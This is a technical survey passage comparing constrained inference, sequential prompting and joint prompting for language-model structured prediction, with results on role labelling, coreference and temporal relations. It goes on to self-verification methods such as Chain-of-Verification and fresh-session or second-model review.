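The table shows results for Llama-8B. The scores are macro F1 before and after inference, using the best number of worked examples for each method. The violations are from before inference, listed first for the rule that roles must fit the theme, then for the rule against repeated roles. The time is for prompting the model about one tweet with three entities.

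| Scoring method | How it works | Themes | Roles | Violations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | Probability of "true" for each label | 0.466 → 0.521 | 0.378 → 0.408 | 1,195 and 102 | 12 s |
| Multiple choice | Probability of the letter for each label | 0.447 → 0.512 | 0.273 → 0.321 | 1,133 and 234 | 2 s |
| Repeated sampling | Share of ten answers with that label | 0.419 → 0.447 | 0.276 → 0.317 | 1,241 and 128 | 12 s |
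| Stated confidence | Average confidence the model reports for each label | 0.418 → 0.437 | 0.180 → 0.274 | 1,275 and 312 | 179 s |
| Generating the tweet | Probability of the tweet's text, given the label | 0.426 → 0.483 | 0.211 → 0.245 | 1,072 and 338 | 274 s |

Inference removed every violation and raised F1 with all five methods. It added an average of 0.11 seconds per tweet. For a biomedical document with 154 pairs of mentions, it added about 3 seconds to a prompting time of between 12 and 535 seconds. Inference took longer in Mehta and colleagues' experiments on GENIA, a collection of biomedical abstracts. The integer program took 116 minutes in total, compared with 860 minutes for getting answers from Macaw-3B.

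For the roles, the choice of scoring method mattered more than inference. True/false scores without inference did better than any of the other four methods with inference. Training helped even more. With multiple-choice scores, inference raised Llama-8B's average F1 for roles from 0.281 to 0.318. When Pauk and Pacheco also trained a small model to adjust the scores, with inference as part of the training, F1 reached 0.512. Training Llama-8B itself the same way raised it to 0.662. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) takes the same approach to multiple-choice questions with options such as "neither A nor B". It adjusts the model's scores for the individual answers, then uses an integer program to find the option that fits them.

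### What GPT-5's joint answers suggest

Inference removed all 817 of GPT-5's violations but barely raised its macro F1. In the table below, the first number is for themes and the second is for roles. The results for separate prompts use repeated sampling, the only scoring method Pauk and Pacheco report for GPT-5 with those prompts.

| Model | Separate | Separate with inference | All-at-once |
|---|---|---|---|
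| Llama-8B | 0.419, 0.276 | 0.447, 0.317 | 0.456, 0.357 |
| Llama-70B | 0.454, 0.361 | 0.494, 0.399 | 0.506, 0.401 |
| GPT-5 | 0.563, 0.456 | 0.567, 0.473 | 0.577, 0.535 |

All-at-once prompting did best for all three models, although its lead over inference was very small for Llama-70B. A model that processes the theme and roles together may produce better labels, while inference is limited to labels that the model scored separately.

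However, repeated sampling is a rough scoring method. If the correct label never appears in ten answers, it scores zero, the same as a label that makes no sense, so the scores don't help inference select it. With true/false scores and inference, Llama-8B reached 0.521 for themes and 0.408 for roles, better than its all-at-once result. GPT-5's large gain on roles might therefore be smaller if the comparison used finer scores.

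The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of exposure to earlier answers. A model given the whole task in one prompt, as GPT-5 was, may work out all the labels before writing the first one, in which case its earlier answers would contribute little to the later ones. It couldn't do this in sequential prompting because it wouldn't have the later questions yet.

### When inference lowers accuracy

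Removing contradictions sometimes made the answers worse. The table gives some of Pauk and Pacheco's results.

| Task | Model and scoring method | Worked examples | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, OntoNotes | Llama-8B, stated confidence | 0 | 0.423 | 0.291 |
| Coreference, OntoNotes | Mistral-7B, true/false | 0 | 0.747 | 0.729 |
| Coreference, GENIA | Llama-8B, generating the text | 0 | 0.357 | 0.305 |
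| Coreference, GENIA | Mistral-7B, stated confidence | 0 | 0.599 | 0.577 |
| Moral themes | Llama-8B, repeated sampling | 2 | 0.492 | 0.475 |

Pauk and Pacheco suspect that transitivity didn't help with stated confidence and generated text because the original answers were so poor. That fits the first and third rows, but not Mistral-7B's true/false answers on OntoNotes, which had an F1 of 0.747 and 9,540 violations, fewer than in any other test on that collection. Inference usually helped on coreference when the prompt included worked examples. With five examples, it raised the best OntoNotes score from 0.834 to 0.842 and the best GENIA score from 0.799 to 0.823.

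Inference can make answers less accurate because it favors high-scoring links, even when they are wrong. Take "Al requested Bob to give him the pen", where "him" is Al. Suppose the correct link between "Al" and "him" scores 1, the wrong link between "him" and "Bob" scores 2, and the wrong link between "Al" and "Bob" scores −4. If the model judged each link separately, it would accept the first two and reject the third, getting one of the three answers wrong. To make the answers consistent, the integer program keeps the link between "him" and "Bob" and drops the correct one, which leaves two answers wrong.

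Inference can also lower accuracy on single answers while raising it on whole structures. For T5-3B on QA-SRL wiki, question-level accuracy fell from 63.84% to 62.11%, while structure-level accuracy rose from 36.17% to 38.75%. Inference must have fixed every error in some structures while replacing correct answers with wrong ones in others, some of which may have been entirely correct before.

### Combining sequential prompting with inference

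A user can apply constrained inference to the scores from sequential prompts, and for Flan-T5-XL this combination worked better than either method alone. The scores are awkward to use, however, because each one depends on the earlier answers in its prompt. For three questions, a search that took this into account would look for the valid set of answers with the highest value of

$$\log P(y_1) + \log P(y_2 \mid y_1) + \log P(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2)$$

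The model's sequential run provides only the scores that follow its original answers, $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$. With log-probabilities as scores, the search therefore maximizes

$$\log P(y_1) + \log P(y_2 \mid \hat{y}_1) + \log P(y_3 \mid \hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2)$$

The two expressions are certain to agree only if the search keeps the first two original answers.

The mismatch can hide a mistake that separate prompts would reveal. Suppose the model slightly prefers "Elrond gave Aragorn" to "Elrond" as the giver, with edge lengths of 0 and 0.1. It strongly prefers "Aragorn" (0) to "the sword" (3) when asked separately for the recipient. The two top phrases overlap, so the search looks for an alternative and finds the correct pair, "Elrond" and "Aragorn", with a total length of 0.1. In a sequence, the second prompt would contain "Elrond gave Aragorn". A model that follows the no-overlap rule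 might then prefer "the sword" (0) to "Aragorn" (3). The two top phrases would no longer overlap, so the search would accept them, although both are wrong.

To avoid the mismatch, the user would have to ask each later question again for every combination of earlier answers. With 20 candidate phrases per question, three questions would need 1 + 20 + 400 = 421 prompts instead of three. A beam search over whole sets of answers would need fewer prompts, but it might drop the best set early.

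Even then, the scores may be inconsistent with each other, because they can depend on the order of the questions. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, address this by asking each question repeatedly. They start with an answer to every question, then pick one question at random and ask it again with all the other current answers in the prompt, in random order. The new answer replaces the old one, and the process repeats. Like constrained inference, this lets later answers change earlier ones, but each new score is based on the current answers.

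Choi and colleagues had models judge whether proposed answers were true or false. The table shows the models' accuracy with 64 answers at a time, some from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and some from GSM8K, the school mathematics problems.

| Model and task | Fixed order | Random order | Repeated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 71.4% | 72.0% | 74.4% |
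| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 75.7% | 79.2% | 88.8% |
| OLMo-3-32B, TruthfulQA | 69.6% | 70.6% | 77.6% |
| OLMo-3-32B, GSM8K | 78.3% | 80.3% | 86.9% |

With only four proposed answers at a time, OLMo-3-32B did slightly worse on TruthfulQA when it answered repeatedly (66.4%) than in a single pass in random order (68.0%). These figures measure accuracy, not how often answers contradict each other. Repeated questioning doesn't guarantee validity, because the proof that the process settles into a stable pattern assumes that every possible answer keeps a probability above zero. A contradictory set of answers can therefore appear in any round. A user who needs a valid structure would still have to restrict the answers or run constrained inference at the end.

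## Whether fewer contradictions mean more correct answers

Removing contradictions can lower accuracy because a contradiction shows only that at least one answer is wrong, and consistent answers can all be wrong.

Suppose that in a story, Ana applies for a job, then goes to an interview, then receives an offer. A model that reverses the order places the offer before the interview, the interview before the application, and the offer before the application. These answers don't contradict each other, but all three are wrong. Another model correctly places the application before the interview and the interview before the offer, but places the offer before the application. It gets two of the three answers right despite contradicting itself.

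Three events form three pairs, so asking which event in each pair came first has eight possible sets of answers. Six sets describe a possible order, and they contain 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 correct answers. The other two are contradictory, and they contain 2 and 1. Both groups average 1.5, so if a model guesses at random, its consistent sets contain no more correct answers on average than its contradictory ones. Consistency is more informative when a model is usually right. If each answer is independently correct 90% of the time, all three are correct in 73% of all sets and 80% of consistent sets.

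Temporal relation extraction, the task of deciding when the events in a text happened relative to one another, is a good test of how consistency and accuracy are related. Its constraints are strict, and people can label the correct answers.

### Consistent but wrong timelines

Sakhawat and colleagues wrote 360 stories and labelled every pair of selected events with one of the 13 relations between time intervals that James Allen set out in 1983, such as "before", "during" and "overlaps". They used all-at-once prompting, in which the models filled in each story's table of relations from a single prompt. The researchers checked whether the two cells for each pair conflicted and whether any timeline could satisfy all the relations in a table.

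| Model | Pairs with conflicting answers | Tables covering every pair that fit some timeline | Correct answers, on pairs all four models answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.3% | 87.6% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 6.4% | 62.2% | 78.6% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 21.3% | 32.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 37.6% | 16.7% | 64.2% |

A fifth model, Mistral-Nemo, produced almost no usable answers.

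DeepSeek almost never contradicted itself, but 24.7% of all its answers were wrong. GPT-6-Luna contradicted itself about 20 times as often and was nearly as accurate on the shared pairs. The two most consistent models were also the two most accurate, but Qwen was more accurate than Gemini despite contradicting itself more.

A program could be perfectly consistent without reading the stories if it treated the listed order of events as the order in which they happened. It would answer "before" for every pair in that order and "after" for every reversed pair. These answers would be correct for 60.7% of pairs, because "before" is by far the most common label, but the program's macro F1, which weights the 13 relations equally, would be only 0.058.

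A model can misplace an event and still give consistent answers if it relates the other events to that wrong position. Flashbacks make this mistake more likely, because a model that assumes events happened in the order the story tells them will produce a coherent but incorrect timeline. DeepSeek got 73.9% of its before/after answers right when the story and the event list both presented the later event first, compared with 91% to 92% otherwise.

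Mistakes also tended to occur together. DeepSeek's correct answers followed from two of its other correct answers 78.1% of the time. For pairs it got wrong or left blank, its other correct answers implied the right relation only 4.1% of the time. Its correct answers therefore seldom contradicted its wrong ones.

The human labels contained contradictions too, in 32 of the 360 stories. All of them involved the relation "meets", where one event ends exactly when the next begins. If A meets B and B meets C, A must end before C begins, but the annotators labelled A as meeting C. A model that gave the logically required answer here would be marked wrong.

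### Repairing the contradictions

Sakhawat and colleagues also used a solver to find a complete, consistent table that kept as many of a model's answers as possible. Accuracy over all pairs rose by 5.8 to 13.9 percentage points, but nearly all the gain came from filling in blanks, which had counted as wrong. On the pairs the models had answered, accuracy changed by at most 2.5 points, and by less than 0.1 for DeepSeek. Macro F1 rose or fell by at most 0.013.

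The researchers tested whether logic contributed to the gain by keeping the models' answers unchanged and filling every blank with "before". The table shows the results for three of the models.

| Model | Accuracy: original | Repaired | Blanks filled with "before" | Macro F1: original | Repaired | Blanks filled with "before" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 45.2% | 59.1% | 70.2% | 0.270 | 0.278 | 0.284 |
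| Gemini | 32.8% | 41.7% | 58.2% | 0.128 | 0.132 | 0.142 |
| Qwen | 20.2% | 29.5% | 59.4% | 0.119 | 0.129 | 0.147 |

Guessing the most common label beat the solver on both measures, even though the tables could still contain contradictions. The solver had only the model's written answers, with no measure of how strongly the model preferred them. When it changed an answer, the new one was often wrong. In one version, it replaced 371 of Gemini's correct answers with wrong ones and corrected 351 mistakes.

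An earlier study found that greater consistency could even coincide with lower accuracy. In *Analysing zero-shot temporal relation extraction on clinical notes using temporal consistency*, Kougia, Sedova and colleagues (2024) asked older models five yes/no questions about each pair of medical events, one for each possible temporal relation. They put all five questions in one prompt or asked them one at a time in a chat, which resembles sequential prompting. A consistent model should answer yes to exactly one relation per pair, and its relations should be transitive across pairs.

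| Model | Questions | Pairs with exactly one relation | Transitivity satisfied | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | together | 71.67% | 82.35% | 0.367 |
| Llama 2 70B | one at a time | 30.55% | 60.39% | 0.615 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | together | 59.94% | 71.20% | 0.491 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | one at a time | 37.60% | 68.99% | 0.576 |
| Gemma 7B | together | 2.67% | 63.04% | 0.564 |
| Gemma 7B | one at a time | 3.82% | 60.00% | 0.401 |

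Llama 2 was most consistent with all five questions in one prompt, but its F1 was much higher when it answered them one at a time. Mixtral showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Gemma was the exception, with better transitivity and a higher F1 when the questions were in one prompt.

The scoring explains part of this. When asked one question at a time, Llama 2 answered yes to more than one relation for 16,211 of the 27,540 pairs. Each extra yes was a contradiction, but it was also another chance to include the right relation. Kougia and colleagues removed these extra guesses by using an integer program to leave exactly one relation per pair. Recall then fell from 0.710 to 0.549 while precision stayed at 0.549, which lowered F1 from 0.615 to 0.549.

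The same repair left F1 almost unchanged, at 0.366, for the answers Llama 2 had given together. Both sets of answers were now free of contradictions, but one had 1.5 times as many correct relations as the other.

### Labelling all the events at once

Eirew, Bar and Dagan (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, compared asking GPT-4o about each pair of events separately with asking it for all the relations in a document together. In the pairwise version, the model answered questions about one possible relation after another until it said yes. The researchers then improved the joint version in three steps:

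- The model first wrote a timeline of the events in ordinary prose, then labelled the pairs.
- It did this five times, and the most frequent label for each pair won.
- An integer program replaced the vote. It used the share of the five runs that gave each label as a score and chose the best set of labels without contradictions.

The table gives F1, in percent, on four collections. The last column is the average number of broken transitivity constraints per document in OmniTemp, a collection of news summaries that three student annotators labelled for Eirew and colleagues.

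| Method | MATRES | TB-Dense | NT-6 | OmniTemp | Contradictions, OmniTemp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 56.6 | 42.8 | 49.3 | 67.2 | 29 |
| Joint | 59.0 | 37.7 | 48.4 | 62.3 | 10 |
| Joint with timeline | 58.4 | 39.1 | 52.2 | 68.5 | 7 |
| Timeline and voting | 58.0 | 39.3 | 55.6 | 72.4 | 9 |
| Timeline, five runs and repair | 63.0 | 42.8 | 58.4 | 74.5 | 0 |

Joint answering alone removed about two thirds of the contradictions on OmniTemp, but F1 fell by 4.9 points. It also did worse than pairwise questioning on TB-Dense and slightly worse on NT-6. It did better only on MATRES, where all labelled pairs are events in the same or neighbouring sentences. On OmniTemp, joint answering was also much more accurate for such pairs than for distant ones.

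The final method's gains over pairwise questioning come mostly from the added steps: the timeline, voting and repair. On OmniTemp, the timeline raised F1 by 6.2 points, voting by 3.9 and repair by 2.1. Voting raised F1 even though contradictions increased slightly, from 7 to 9. On MATRES, joint answering added 2.4 points over pairwise questioning and repair added 5.0, while the timeline and voting slightly lowered F1.

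Unlike in the other two studies, repair raised F1 on all four collections. One likely reason is that the vote shares gave the integer program better scores. If four of five runs output "before" and one outputs "after", the program gives up "after" more readily than "before". The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers ran the voting and repair versions only once per collection, and F1 for the two simpler joint methods had a standard deviation of up to 2.8 points between runs.

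Joint answering has a clearer advantage in cost. A document with $n$ events has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or 153 for 18 events, and pairwise questioning needs at least one call for each. The joint method needs one call, or five with voting, although documents with more than about 200 pairs must be split. On OmniTemp, the average cost per document fell from $0.70 to $0.03 for a single joint answer and $0.15 for five. The average time fell from 420 seconds to 60 for a single answer, but only to 354 for five with repair.

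The pairwise questions also had a different format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting the model see its other answers. But on OmniTemp, at least, accuracy fell even though contradictions dropped sharply.

### Contradictions as a warning sign

Contradictions can help a user find mistakes without knowing the correct answers. The simplest check is to ask two opposite questions, such as whether A happened before B and whether A happened after B. If exactly one answer should be yes, a single wrong answer produces a contradiction, but two wrong answers are consistent with each other and go undetected.

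Suppose a model gets each question wrong 20% of the time. The value of the check depends on how often the second answer is wrong when the first one is:

| Second answer wrong, if the first is wrong | Contradictory pairs | Consistent but wrong pairs | Share of consistent pairs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent mistakes) | 32% | 4% | 94% |
| 60% | 16% | 12% | 86% |
| 100% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

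In the first row, agreement is good evidence that the answers are right. In the last row, the model's second answer always fits its first, so agreement is no evidence that either is right. The user sees no contradictions, but the model makes just as many mistakes.

An early test of GPT-4 gave results very close to the first row. In *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked it 224 pairs of opposite before/after questions, each question in its own prompt. GPT-4 answered both questions correctly in 64.3% of pairs, contradicted itself in 31.3%, and was consistent but wrong in the remaining 4.5%. Checking for contradictions would therefore have caught about seven in eight of the pairs that contained a mistake.

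Contradictions can become less useful for finding mistakes when a model sees one answer while giving another, even if its accuracy improves. Kim and Hwang's counterfactual prompts made Llama-3-8B more accurate on a version of the same test, but the share of pairs with a mistake that contradictions exposed fell from four fifths to about half. Sequential prompting creates the same problem. Seeing earlier answers may help the model answer correctly, but it also makes agreement between the answers weaker evidence that they are correct.

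### Checking a draft without seeing it

Chain-of-Verification has a model check its own draft by asking separate questions about it. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a draft list of politicians born in New York that includes Hillary Clinton. The model asks where each politician was born, answers "Chicago" for Clinton, and removes her from the list.

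They tested several versions on Llama 65B, now a very old model. Only one version let the model see its draft while it answered the check questions. The table gives precision for two kinds of lists and, for biographies, the percentage of stated facts that an automated fact-checker supported.

| Version | Lists of people by profession and birthplace | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
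|---|---|---|---|
| Draft without checks | 0.17 | 0.12 | 55.9 |
| Draft visible | 0.29 | 0.15 | 60.8 |
| Draft hidden, all questions in one prompt | 0.36 | 0.21 | not tested |
| Draft hidden, each question in its own prompt | 0.32 | 0.22 | 63.7 |
| The same, plus a separate comparison with the draft | not tested | not tested | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helped on all three tasks. Dhuliawala and colleagues explain that a model tends to repeat false statements from its own earlier text when that text is in the prompt. Answering each check question without the other answers in the prompt made less difference, and it slightly lowered precision on the first kind of list.

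The largest gain on biographies came from an extra step in which the model compared its answer to each check question with the draft and flagged any conflict. The model needs to see both texts for this step, but only after it has answered the question without the draft. A user could treat related questions the same way, asking them separately first and showing the model all the answers only when it has to resolve a contradiction.

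Some of the improvement came from listing fewer names. On the first kind of list, the best version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

The method works best when a model has learned a fact but fails to use it in the draft. Only about 17% of the names in Llama 65B's lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. If the model hasn't learned the fact, a separate question may produce the same mistake.

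That may be why the method did little in a newer test on scientific questions. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), four models answered the check questions independently of the draft. The error rate went from 21.7% to 18.8% for molecular formulas and from 5.8% to 6.0% for crystal structures, which the researchers regard as essentially unchanged. They found no improvement on questions about the energy of forming a compound either.

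### Fresh sessions and second models

Newer evidence on whether a model checks its work better without the original conversation is mixed. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 looked for 150 mistakes planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Its F1 score was 28.6% when it reviewed only the finished text in a fresh session, and 21.7% when it reviewed the text a second time in the original session, with the first review visible. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to the fresh session's score to rule out chance. Song excluded one run because of doubts about its records and calls the remaining records unverified.

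Extra context can also make reasoning models check themselves less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had models continue from there. When the prompt also contained unrelated text or earlier conversation turns, models were more likely to stop reasoning at that point and used fewer words typical of self-checking.

Models may be worse at catching their own mistakes than those of others. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most of the models tested corrected errors presented as someone else's but missed them in their own output. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at detecting errors in its own solutions to difficult mathematics problems than in other models' solutions.

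Comparing answers can't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time, even when each answer is generated separately. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors. As models get larger, errors that vary between attempts become much rarer, but self-consistent errors stay about as common or even increase. Contradictions may therefore reveal a smaller share of a larger model's mistakes. All four types of detection method tested in the study performed poorly on self-consistent errors. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) similarly reports that, across 16 models, detection scores were more closely related to whether an answer stayed the same under different prompts than to whether it was correct.

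Self-consistent errors often differ between models, so a second model can help detect them. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that these errors were easier to detect with added evidence from another model's internal state. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found that one fresh-session review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the planted mistakes, compared with 42.7% for two fresh-session reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. Different models also share many mistakes. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models which found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.
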